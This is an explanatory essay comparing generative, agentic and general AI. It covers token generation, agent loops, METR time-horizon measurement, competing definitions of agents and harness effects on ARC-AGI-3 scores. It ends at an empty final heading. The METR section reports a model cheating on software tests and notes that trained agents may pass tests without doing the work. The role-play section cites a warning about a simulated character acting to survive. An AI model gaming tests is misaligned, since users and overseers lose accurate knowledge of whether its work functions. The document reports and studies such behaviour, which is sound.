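# Generative, agentic and general AI: where the categories overlap and where their boundaries are disputed

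## What "generative", "agentic" and "general" each describe

Companies, journalists and researchers commonly sort AI systems into generative AI, agentic AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI). Generative AI produces new content, such as text, images, audio, video or code, from patterns learned in training. Agentic AI pursues a goal over several steps by acting, observing the result and choosing its next action. AGI is AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. Most writers still treat it as hypothetical, though some say it has already arrived.

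"Generative" describes what a system produces, "agentic" describes how it operates, and "general" describes how wide its abilities are. Because these are different properties, they don't fit well on a single scale, although many accounts arrange them as successive levels of one. For example, if a traveller wants to catch a ferry, a generative system can write an answer about departure times. An agent can look up the timetable, find the morning boat full, try the afternoon one and buy a ticket. Neither ability shows how general the system is, that is, whether it could also translate a contract or diagnose a faulty boiler.

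Agenticness and generality both come in degrees. People easily confuse agenticness with autonomy and self-direction. Autonomy is how far a system acts without human direction or approval. It depends on permission as well as ability, so the ferry agent becomes less autonomous, though no less able, if its owner makes it ask before paying. Self-direction means choosing one's own goals. An agent that works out the whole route to a destination someone else set is not choosing its own goal.

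### How a language model generates text

Most current chatbots and agents run on large language models, which are neural networks trained on very large collections of text. These models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, x₁, …, xₙ, a model computes, for each token xₙ₊₁ in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next, P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ).

Suppose the text so far is "The ferry leaves at", and the model gives a probability of 0.30 to "noon", 0.25 to "six", 0.10 to "dawn" and 0.35 to all other tokens together. Software then draws one token at random in proportion to these probabilities. If it draws "six", it adds the word to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next token. If "o'clock" now has a probability of 0.20, the chance of getting "six o'clock" from the original text was 0.25 × 0.20, or 0.05. This repeats until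 the software draws a token that marks the end of the answer. Developers can increase the chance of drawing the more likely tokens, or always take the most likely one, without changing the rest of the procedure.

The probabilities come from training, not from looking up a ferry timetable. During training, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the network's internal connections so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the number of training examples in the billions or trillions. Developers then train the model further by rewarding answers that people prefer or that pass a program's check. Many image generators instead start from random noise and remove it in stages, but they also make new content from learned patterns.

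Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, use the same loop. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, explained in a 2025 talk that the model still predicts the next token, and each finished step becomes input for the next (transcribed in Rev, *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*, 2025).

Training on a narrow task can produce broad abilities. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), George Musser reports an argument for this by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google. Predicting the next word well requires grammar and considerable knowledge about the world, so Agüera y Arcas thinks a system that masters language also gains a much broader capacity. Human minds seem to work differently. Musser notes that people who lose language through brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess. If Agüera y Arcas is right about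 language models, generation is a cause of their generality, but a system might also become general by another route.

### Models, harnesses and benchmarks

The model is the trained network itself, and the product people use usually contains much more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components.

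A harness, also called a scaffold, is the software around a model that supplies its tools, keeps its memory and selects the input it receives at each step. If the model generates a line of text in an agreed format that requests a timetable, the harness can run the search, add the result to the text and start the token loop again. A tool call is a piece of output that the harness executes in this way, such as a search, a command or a click. Researchers disagree about how much of this software a chat model needs to count as an agent.

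"Agentic" describes, at least in part, the assembled system rather than the model alone. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), agents often comply with harmful requests more readily than the same underlying language models do when run as chatbots. A safe model is therefore not enough to make an agent safe, because the agent's prompts, tools and surroundings also matter.

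A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Researchers use benchmarks to measure performance, which is how well a system does a task, usually compared with people. Generality is the range of different tasks a system can do at a stated standard, so evidence for it has to come from many kinds of task. A system can have a high level of one and very little of the other. Musser's examples are the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. Benchmark scores often overstate how useful a system will be for real work.

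### Where the terms came from

The term "generative" comes from statistics. A discriminative model estimates the probability of a label given some data, such as the probability that an email is spam. A generative model estimates the distribution of the data themselves, which can then be used to draw new examples. The Russian mathematician Andrey Markov modelled text this way more than a century ago, when he analysed the sequence of vowels and consonants in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*. In the 1980s and 1990s, engineers also used the term "generative planning" for programs that many people would now call agentic, because they generate a sequence of actions to reach a goal.

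From about 2014, deep learning made it practical to generate convincing images. The transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017, did the same for long passages of text. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, "generative AI" became the name of a product category. This popular sense is looser than the statistical one because it depends on a system's output, whatever kind of distribution the system has learned.

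The term "agent" has a separate history. In the 1970s, the computer scientist Carl Hewitt and colleagues described computation as the work of independent "actors" that exchange messages, and later research on software agents drew on this idea. By the 1990s, researchers were building agents around explicit beliefs, goals and plans, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook defined an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. Students still learn this definition, which even a thermostat meets. The phrase "agentic AI" came into use around 2023, as developers connected language models to outside tools, and spread in 2024, partly through the researcher Andrew Ng. It usually implies a language model, which the textbook definition of an agent does not require.

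The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about arms races. Gubrud defined advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can be used in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind, from organising a mine to planning a battle. He did not require such systems to be conscious or to choose their own goals. He was worried partly about a war machine that "can be ordered into action without delay or resistance", which is nearly the opposite of a self-directing system.

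The name caught on only after others came up with it again. Ben Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on human-level AI under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper a few years later. In a 2013 interview with the research institute MIRI, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, he explained that "Real AI" had seemed too edgy, since narrow AI is real AI as well. "Strong AI", which Ray Kurzweil was using, implied that a chess machine like Deep Blue was weak, and the philosopher John Searle had already given the phrase another meaning.

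Goertzel was never quite happy with "general" either, because every real system will be better at some problems than at others. None can be totally general, though some can be more general than others. Later definitions of AGI differ in how much they require. In *AGI: Definitions and Potential Impacts*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gives the common definition as a hypothetical system that matches or exceeds human-level capabilities across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. For its own purposes, METR uses a stricter definition, a system that automates most non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that take months.

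### The single progression

Huang has probably done more than anyone to popularise the industry's version of the sequence, though he has changed its steps from talk to talk. At the CES trade show in January 2025, he went from "perception AI", which recognises images, words and sounds, to generative AI and then to "physical AI", which can reason, plan and act (NVIDIA, 2025). Two months later, in a keynote transcribed by Rev, he added agentic AI as a separate step between generative and physical AI. He defined agentic AI as AI that can understand its circumstances, reason about a problem, plan, use tools and take action. He defined physical AI as AI that understands things like friction, inertia, and cause and effect, an understanding that robots need.

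In a March 2026 keynote, Huang described AI as progressing from perceiving to generating, then to reasoning, and then to being able to "actually do work" (transcript in NVIDIA, 2026). He used ChatGPT as the example of generation, OpenAI's o1 model as the example of reasoning, and Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code as the example of work.

None of these versions puts AGI at the top, but others do. *AI-arrgghhh! Four types of AI (fear and loathing in Silicon Valley etc)*, James Blackman's early 2025 guide for the trade publication RCR Wireless, moves from generative to agentic to physical AI and "ultimately" to AGI. Blackman describes agentic AI as an empowered version of generative AI, physical AI as an agentic system with a body, and AGI as something that "combines all of the above, and more".

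The sequence is persuasive partly because the best-known products appeared in roughly this order, and because most of today's prominent agents are built on generative models, which makes "agentic" look like generative AI with something added. Computation per task has also risen. An agent generates far more tokens for one job than a chatbot does for one reply, and Huang estimated in 2026 that the computing needed for the work had grown about 10,000-fold in two years. He multiplied this by a hundredfold growth in use to get a millionfold increase in demand. Huang sells the chips that meet this demand, and he told his 2025 audience that each wave opens new markets, so the sequence is also a sales forecast. His commercial interest doesn't make the sequence wrong about the products, but the three properties could be quite separate even if computation per task rises.

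The order also depends on which system one starts from. Deep Blue, which chose move after move in pursuit of a win, beat the world chess champion in 1997, a quarter of a century before ChatGPT. Blackman's own description of agentic AI includes rule-based systems, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and planning algorithms, none of which requires a generative model. "Physical" describes where a system acts, which is separate from the breadth of its abilities. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, has a body but can do very few kinds of task.

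### The eight combinations

Treating each property as yes or no gives eight possible combinations. This is crude because two of the properties come in degrees, so the result depends on the cut-offs. Here "generative" means that the system's main output is new content, and "agentic" means that it pursues a goal over several steps. "General" means that it gives usable results in many unrelated subjects. This is a much lower bar than AGI, which would leave every "yes" in the third column open to dispute if it were the standard.

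Even with the lower bar, people can disagree about whether particular systems are general. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the broader term "general-purpose AI" for any system that can perform a variety of tasks, and lists language systems, image generators, robotics systems and AI agents as types. It also includes AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, because researchers can adapt such models to several jobs. Under that definition, an image generator would move out of the narrow half of the grid.

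If each level of the progression contained the levels below it, every agentic system would also be generative, and every general system would be both. A Go program and a plain chat model do not fit this pattern. A defender of the progression can answer that a chat model is not AGI, so it has not skipped the agentic level. The Go program is harder to explain, unless the progression is meant to cover only products built on language models.

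| Generative | Agentic | General | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | A pocket calculator or a spam filter |
| Yes | No | No | An image generator such as Midjourney. Disputed: it also counts as general-purpose AI on a broad definition |
| No | Yes | No | A Go program |
| No | No | Yes | Disputed. A text encoder turns writing on any subject into numbers for searching or sorting, but completes few tasks by itself |
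| Yes | Yes | No | Disputed. A customer-service agent whose harness permits only refunds and bookings is narrow, but the model inside it may be broad |
| Yes | No | Yes | A chat model without tools |
| No | Yes | Yes | Empty. AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent for any environment, fits on paper, but no computer can run it |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A coding agent such as Claude Code. Disputed: the model is broad, but the product is mainly for software work |

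## A chat model given tools: when generating text becomes acting

A chat model can explain how to repair a broken program, but it can't open the program's file. If developers connect the same model to a harness, it can open the file, change it and check whether the change worked. The model still only generates tokens, but some of them form tool calls, which the harness carries out.

### The agent loop

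Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex does this. Without the engineering details, the procedure is short:

1. Start a text with the developer's instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request.
2. Give the whole text to the model, which generates a message.
3. Append the message to the text.
4. If the message contains a tool call, run it, append the result and go back to step 2.
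5. If it doesn't, show the message to the user and stop.

Suppose a programmer has a small program that calculates ferry arrival times in minutes after midnight. A day has 1,440 minutes. One of the program's two tests fails, and the programmer asks the agent to fix it. The table shows what the model might write on each pass through the loop and what the harness would then append.

| Pass | The model writes | The harness appends |
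|---|---|---|
| 1 | A call to run the tests | Morning ferry: passed. Late ferry: failed, expected 00:30 but got 24:30 |
| 2 | A call to read the program | The code, including `total = depart + duration` |
| 3 | A call to change that line to `total = depart + duration - 1440` | File saved |
| 4 | A call to run the tests | Late ferry: passed. Morning ferry: failed, expected 10:00 but got -14:00 |
| 5 | A call to change the line to `total = (depart + duration) % 1440` | File saved |
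| 6 | A call to run the tests | Both tests passed |
| 7 | "Arrival times now wrap round at midnight, and both tests pass." | Nothing. The loop ends |

On the third pass, the model subtracted a whole day from every arrival time, which fixed the late crossing but broke the morning one. The next test run revealed the mistake, and the model corrected it by taking the remainder after division by 1,440. Nobody had written this sequence of steps in advance. Real requests often take more passes. In an example from ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, the agent reads several files before it edits anything, and later fixes a style problem reported by a program that checks code.

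A tool call in Codex contains the tool's name, the command and an identifier. The harness repeats the identifier beside the result. Codex's opening text lists the folders the agent may write to and explains when the agent must ask permission.

Codex sends the whole text again on every pass. If each pass adds 1,000 tokens, a hundred passes send 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or about 5 million tokens. The provider can reuse most of the earlier computation, because each text begins with an exact copy of the one before. But the number of tokens a model can handle at once is limited by its context window. Bolin explains that when the text grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. An agent on a long job may therefore work from an abridged record of what it has already done.

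### From prompting to training

OpenAI trained a model to search the web in 2021, but today's agents are usually traced to *ReAct* (2022), by Shunyu Yao and colleagues at Princeton and Google. They got the loop to work mainly by prompting, giving Google's PaLM model a few worked examples in which a written thought led to an action and the action to an observation. The model then followed the same pattern on new tasks.

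Yao and colleagues tested this on four kinds of task. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the model completed 71% of tasks with the best ReAct prompt and 45% with the best prompt that left out the written thoughts. An earlier system trained on expert demonstrations completed 37%. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, ReAct bought a suitable product 40% of the time, about ten percentage points more than systems trained for the task. When checking factual claims, ReAct was right 61% of the time, compared with 56% for reasoning without tools.

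ReAct did slightly worse on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia pages. The model got 27% right with ReAct and 29% when it reasoned without looking anything up. It often invented facts when it had no tools, while with tools it more often got stuck in a loop or found nothing useful.

Training helped with that. When the team fine-tuned smaller PaLM models on 3,000 successful runs, a model with 8 billion parameters outperformed 62-billion-parameter models that were only prompted on HotpotQA. This training teaches a model to imitate good runs. Developers have since added reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and learns from the results.

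In a common version, the model attempts the same task several times, and a program scores each complete run, such as 1 if the software tests pass and 0 if they fail. If two of eight runs pass, the average is 0.25, so a passing run is 0.75 above average and a failing run is 0.25 below. The algorithm then makes the tokens the model wrote in the passing runs more likely and those in the failing runs less likely, in proportion to these differences. It doesn't train the model to predict the tool results, which the model didn't write.

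DeepSWE, which the Agentica research group and the company Together AI released in 2025, is a well-documented example. The team trained Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, on about 4,500 software tasks with a pass-or-fail reward. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects, rose from 23% to 42%. Other systems soon scored higher, but few leading companies publish their methods in as much detail. OpenAI said in May 2025 that it had used reinforcement learning on coding tasks to train Codex's first model, which could keep running tests until they passed.

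The reward covers the whole run, so it doesn't identify which of fifty tool calls made the difference. Training also requires a reliable way to score the result. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) points out that a program can check code or a calculation, but it may take years to show that a choice of research direction was good. This kind of training has therefore improved agents most where success is easiest to check.

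### Why many steps are harder than one

If each step of a task succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent, the chance of completing n steps without a mistake is pⁿ. At 99% per step, the chance of completing a hundred steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The chance falls to half after ln 0.5 / ln p steps, which is about 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. An improvement that would be hard to notice in a single answer can therefore let a model complete a task ten times as long with the same chance of success.

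The formula treats every mistake as fatal, but the bad edit in the ferry example was not. Suppose an agent goes wrong on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes. Only 0.1% of steps then do lasting damage, and the chance of completing a hundred steps rises from 0.37 to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.90. The repairs take a few extra steps. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents* lists recovery from errors as part of what makes agents powerful, and the arithmetic supports this.

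However, an agent can repair only the mistakes it notices and can undo. If neither test had covered the morning ferry, the third pass would have looked like a success. An agent that buys a non-refundable ticket for the wrong day can't fix this by running another test. The formula still applies to mistakes like these.

Mistakes can also make later mistakes more likely. Akshit Sinha and colleagues tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) by giving models a long series of simple additions, along with the plan and all the necessary facts. Models made more errors once the text contained their own earlier errors, and larger models had the same problem. Models that reasoned before each answer largely avoided it. So the independence assumption can be too pessimistic if an agent corrects its mistakes, or too optimistic if those mistakes lead to more.

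### METR's time horizon

Counting steps is a poor way to compare tasks, because one tool call may rename a file and another may rewrite it. METR instead measures a task by how long it takes a human expert. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time. The horizon isn't the time the agent spends working, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

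METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks. emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of METR's original 2025 study, notes that they earned extra for speed or success and had at most eight hours. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Each agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. The curve has the form

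P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. With h at four hours and b at 1, the agent should complete 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks.

An accumulation of small, random mistakes doesn't fully explain why agents fail on long tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2025 that METR's early data roughly fitted a constant chance of failure for every minute of human work, which is pⁿ with minutes in place of steps. But GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had been a fair coin toss, it would have succeeded six times out of six on only one task in 64. Much of the failure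 must therefore come from particular tasks that the model can't do, however often it tries.

The horizon has grown quickly. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 50 minutes in early 2025, and OpenAI's o3 nearly two hours. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, it found that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, which is about 3.6-fold growth a year. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year.

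The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours, but only five of the suite's 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. People had completed few of the longest tasks under test conditions, so METR had to estimate most of their lengths. The full title of the METR update behind the November figures, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

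In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler tested how much uncertainty about human task times affects METR's results. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But if the human times were wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons themselves would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

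Equal multiples of human time also don't mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

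A model trained to pass tests may also find ways to pass them without doing the work. In June 2026, METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run on the same harness. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that the model's horizon is 11.3 hours if METR counts the cheating runs as failures and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. The lower figure is surely closer to what users want to know, since a program that only appears to work is no use to them. METR's choice of harness for each model can also change the score.

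The more important limit is the kind of work METR measures. Most of its tasks are self-contained software problems with answers a program can check, and METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks. It compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee rather than someone who already knows the project. The November update included work that needs more judgment, such as designing new tests of AI systems. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

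*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with data from inside OpenAI and Google. It puts the 80% horizon of the best models at 26.7 hours in September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate for its internal work, so OpenAI's figure is about 12 minutes. The ratio is uncertain because Naam derived the 26.7 hours from a different index of AI ability, and because some of the real tasks may have been impossible for anyone. Still, METR's own results on messy work would lead one to expect a large gap. The time horizon is good evidence that agents can now carry out long technical tasks, but much weaker evidence about how they would do in most jobs.

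### Who counts as an agent

There is no agreed rule for how much of the loop a system needs before it counts as an agent. The programmer Simon Willison complains in *Building effective agents* that people use the word as if everyone shared their definition. Singapore also acknowledged in its January 2026 governance framework for agentic AI that there is "no consensus on what defines an agent" (quoted in Raji and Bashir, 2026, *Towards Agentic AI Governance*).

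The broadest definition in common use is Russell and Norvig's, which counts even a thermostat as an agent. They meant it as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to separate agents from everything else. It works well for that purpose, but it doesn't help a customer who wants to know whether a product can do more than chat.

Companies use narrower definitions. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes OpenAI's definition of agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". In a 2025 guide for developers, OpenAI added that this excludes simple chatbots and any application in which the model doesn't control the sequence of work. Anthropic divides "agentic systems" into workflows, in which the developer's code fixes the steps, and agents, in which the language model directs its own process and use of tools. Hugging Face's *Workflow vs. Agent* also bases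 the distinction on whether a script or the model picks the next step, and notes that workflows can contain loops too.

Other researchers prefer to measure how agentic a system is on a scale. Yonadav Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in 2023 that a system is more agentic the better it can adapt to achieve complex goals in complex environments with little direct supervision. *AI Agents and Agentic AI* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists the four components of this measure as goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability and independent execution. In Brinnae Bent's 2025 paper, a system must meet some minimum requirements to be an agent, and agents can then be more or less agentic in how they interact with their environment, learn, act without guidance, pursue goals and stay consistent over time.

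Ranjan Sapkota and colleagues (2025) instead distinguish "AI agents", which automate specific tasks, from "agentic AI", in which several agents coordinate. *Emergence of Agentic AI* (Haque, Ridoy and colleagues, 2026) also makes coordination a defining feature, and presents generative AI, AI agents and agentic AI as successive eras. *Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns* (Milosevic and Rabhi, 2026) revises Sapkota's scheme by moving groups of agents into a separate category, so that a single ReAct agent counts as agentic AI.

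Comparing the coding agent with two simpler systems shows where these definitions differ. One is a chatbot that searches the web once before it answers. The other is a fixed workflow for unpaid invoices, in which a program prompts a model to extract the amount owed, prompts it again to draft a reminder, and then sends the email.

| Definition | Chatbot with one search | Invoice workflow | Coding agent |
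|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| OpenAI | Probably not: it answers a question and has little to control | Fits the short definition, but the 2025 guide rules it out | Agent |
| Anthropic | Borderline: the model may choose whether to search, but little else | A workflow, not an agent | Agent |
| Shavit and colleagues | Slightly agentic | Little adaptability, though it may run without supervision | Much more agentic |
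| Sapkota and colleagues | Not agentic AI | Not agentic AI | An AI agent, but agentic AI only if several agents coordinate |

The invoice workflow is the hardest case to classify. It completes a real task unsupervised, which is what many people mean by an agent, yet the model does not determine what happens next. Anthropic's test handles this case best because it identifies how the coding agent differs from the chat model, namely that the model's output determines the sequence of actions. But the test is a poor guide to risk, since a workflow that sends ten thousand wrong reminders may do more damage than an agent that can only edit a test file.

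The practical argument for Sapkota's version is that agents working together can misunderstand one another or pursue conflicting goals, and a separate name draws attention to those problems. But a developer can often divide a job among three agents or give it all to one. It would be odd if the same work, done equally well, stopped being agentic because one agent did it alone.

Milosevic and Rabhi's definition avoids that difficulty but has another. It requires agentic AI to be self-directed, choosing its own goals as well as its methods. A ReAct agent answering a HotpotQA question chooses its searches but not the question. Read strictly, the definition would exclude their own example and nearly all coding agents.

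### Playing a character with goals

On another view, the boundary was never very firm, because a text generator can behave like an agent even without tools. In the 2022 essay "Simulators", the pseudonymous writer Janus described a language model trained only on prediction as a simulator, and the characters in its text as things it simulates. Janus compared the model to the laws of physics, which have no goals even though creatures with goals exist under them. For example, if a prompt begins a story about a detective hunting a thief, the model can write a clever next move for the detective, and with a different prompt it can do the same for the thief.

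Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds developed a similar view in *Role play with large language models* (2023), which they illustrate with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays fairly thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a chat model may not have settled on one. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the answer, it may name a different object that also fits all the earlier replies. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the model is better understood as maintaining many possible characters than as one character with a fixed mind.

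This explains how ReAct could turn a text predictor into an agent with only a few examples. The examples establish a character who looks things up and acts on what it finds, and the model keeps playing that character. The consequences are real even though the goal may belong to the character. Shanahan and colleagues warn that a system playing someone desperate to survive could do serious harm if it had access to email or a bank account, whether or not it "really" wanted anything.

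But a character in a story gets no response from outside the model. When the detective opens a drawer, the model also writes what is inside it. In the ReAct experiments, software stopped the model each time it was about to write an observation, because otherwise it could have made up the search result. In the ferry example, "-14:00" came from running the program, and it showed that the fix the model had just tried hadn't worked. Without that result, the model could have written a convincing account of a successful repair and left the program broken.

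The role-play argument is also strongest for models trained only to predict text. Reinforcement learning on whole runs changes a model according to whether the task succeeded, so the resulting habits may persist across many prompts and characters. One could still say that training has selected a single character, such as an engineer who keeps working until the tests pass. To distinguish these descriptions, researchers would have to measure how easily a new prompt can replace the goal, because a role should be easier to replace than a habit built up over thousands of rewarded runs.

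## One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3: does the ability belong to the model or the system?

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a set of ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games with one harness and 99.9% on the same games with another. The trained network was the same both times, so the 37-point difference came from the harness, even though people usually credit benchmark scores to the model.

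### Games without instructions

The games belong to ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the nonprofit ARC Prize launched in March 2026. The AI researcher François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded ARC Prize in 2024. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes turn-based games with at least six levels each. The player receives a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player is not told what the keys do or how to win. In one game, the player has to discover that one key turns a container, another pours paint from it, and the aim is to copy a pattern in the corner of the grid.

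The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so general knowledge helps little. ARC Prize designed them to test four abilities. A player has to explore, because trying things out is the only way to get information, and model the game by turning observations into rules that predict what will happen next. It also has to work out the goal, then plan a route to it and change the plan when something unexpected happens. ARC Prize calls working out the goal "goal-setting", but this isn't self-direction, because the opening instructions give the model the goal of winning and the designers have already decided what winning means.

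To set a human baseline, ARC Prize paid nearly 500 members of the public to play at a test centre in San Francisco. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, each person had one attempt at a game and the same information as the AI systems. About ten people tried most games, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two people finished. ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve every game is therefore true of people as a group. All ten people who tried the public game r11l finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried bp35 did.

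The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. It excludes people who got stuck, so it describes a typical successful player. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player's count, but that allowed a single lucky run to set the standard.

### How the score works

If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent completes it in a actions, its score for the level is

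S = min((h/a)², 1.15).

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. A level it doesn't complete scores nothing. (The equation in the paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the paper's text and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* both set the maximum at 115%.)

Later levels count for more. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. If a game has n levels and the agent completes the first k, its score for the game is

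E = min( (1 + … + k) / (1 + … + n), (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + … + n) ).

The first term stops an agent from making up for unfinished levels by being very quick on the others. Suppose an agent matches the baseline on the first three levels of a six-level game, takes twice as many actions as the baseline on the fourth and never completes the fifth. Its score is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 21, or 33%. The benchmark score is the average over all games. Only moves in the game count as actions, so reasoning and tool calls don't lower the score, however long they take.

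ARC-AGI-3 counts actions because of how Chollet defines intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined a system's intelligence as its efficiency in acquiring skills over a range of tasks, taking into account what it started with, how much experience it had and how far it had to generalise. Suppose two people start from the same point and learn to play a song equally well, one in an afternoon and the other after a year of practice. On Chollet's definition, the first is more intelligent. ARC Prize accordingly defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

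However, counting actions measures only the experience an agent gets inside the game, and a model may have practised on many similar puzzles during training. ARC Prize suspects that this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, partly because Google's Gemini 3 used their standard colour numbering in its reasoning without being told it. For ARC-AGI-3, it published only 25 games. It keeps another 55 "semi-private" games for testing companies' models through their APIs (the interfaces that let other software call a model) and 55 fully private games for its competition.

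### Two settings that tripled a score

At launch, the best model scored 0.5% on the semi-private games. ARC Prize then studied 160 attempts by two newer models, which scored below 0.5%. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported that the models often noticed what a key did without working out the rule behind it. They also mistook the games for Tetris or Frogger, and sometimes completed a level without learning anything that would help on the next. ARC Prize treated these as weaknesses of the models.

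OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness caused part of the problem. Before each move, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote private reasoning, then a visible reply with its chosen action. The harness made the move and discarded the reasoning. If the model had just worked out how the paint container turned, on its next move it would receive only the record of past moves and its own brief replies. It would have to work out the rule again unless it had included it in a reply.

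OpenAI first changed the settings to keep this reasoning, so each move could build on the thinking behind earlier ones. Sol then spent less time on each move and followed more consistent strategies.

The second setting determined what the model kept from a long game. The official harness dropped the oldest messages whenever the text passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even with one character per cell, at most 42 frames fit. In a long game, the model's early experiments would be gone by the time it reached the later levels. OpenAI replaced this with compaction, which summarises the earlier text instead of deleting it. Codex also uses compaction on long jobs.

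With both settings, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. The higher score was still below the 48% that OpenAI estimates the average human tester scored on the same games.

Sol's official score on the semi-private games was 7.8%, which suggests that they are harder than the public ones. The April paper also says so, but ARC Prize's current testing policy says the opposite. Because the relative difficulty is in doubt, public and semi-private scores shouldn't be compared directly. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% on the public games with the 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored on the semi-private games.

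The Decoder also reports that Chollet, in response, ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general API settings available to every user, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. He acknowledged that this could make comparisons between companies less equal.

### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

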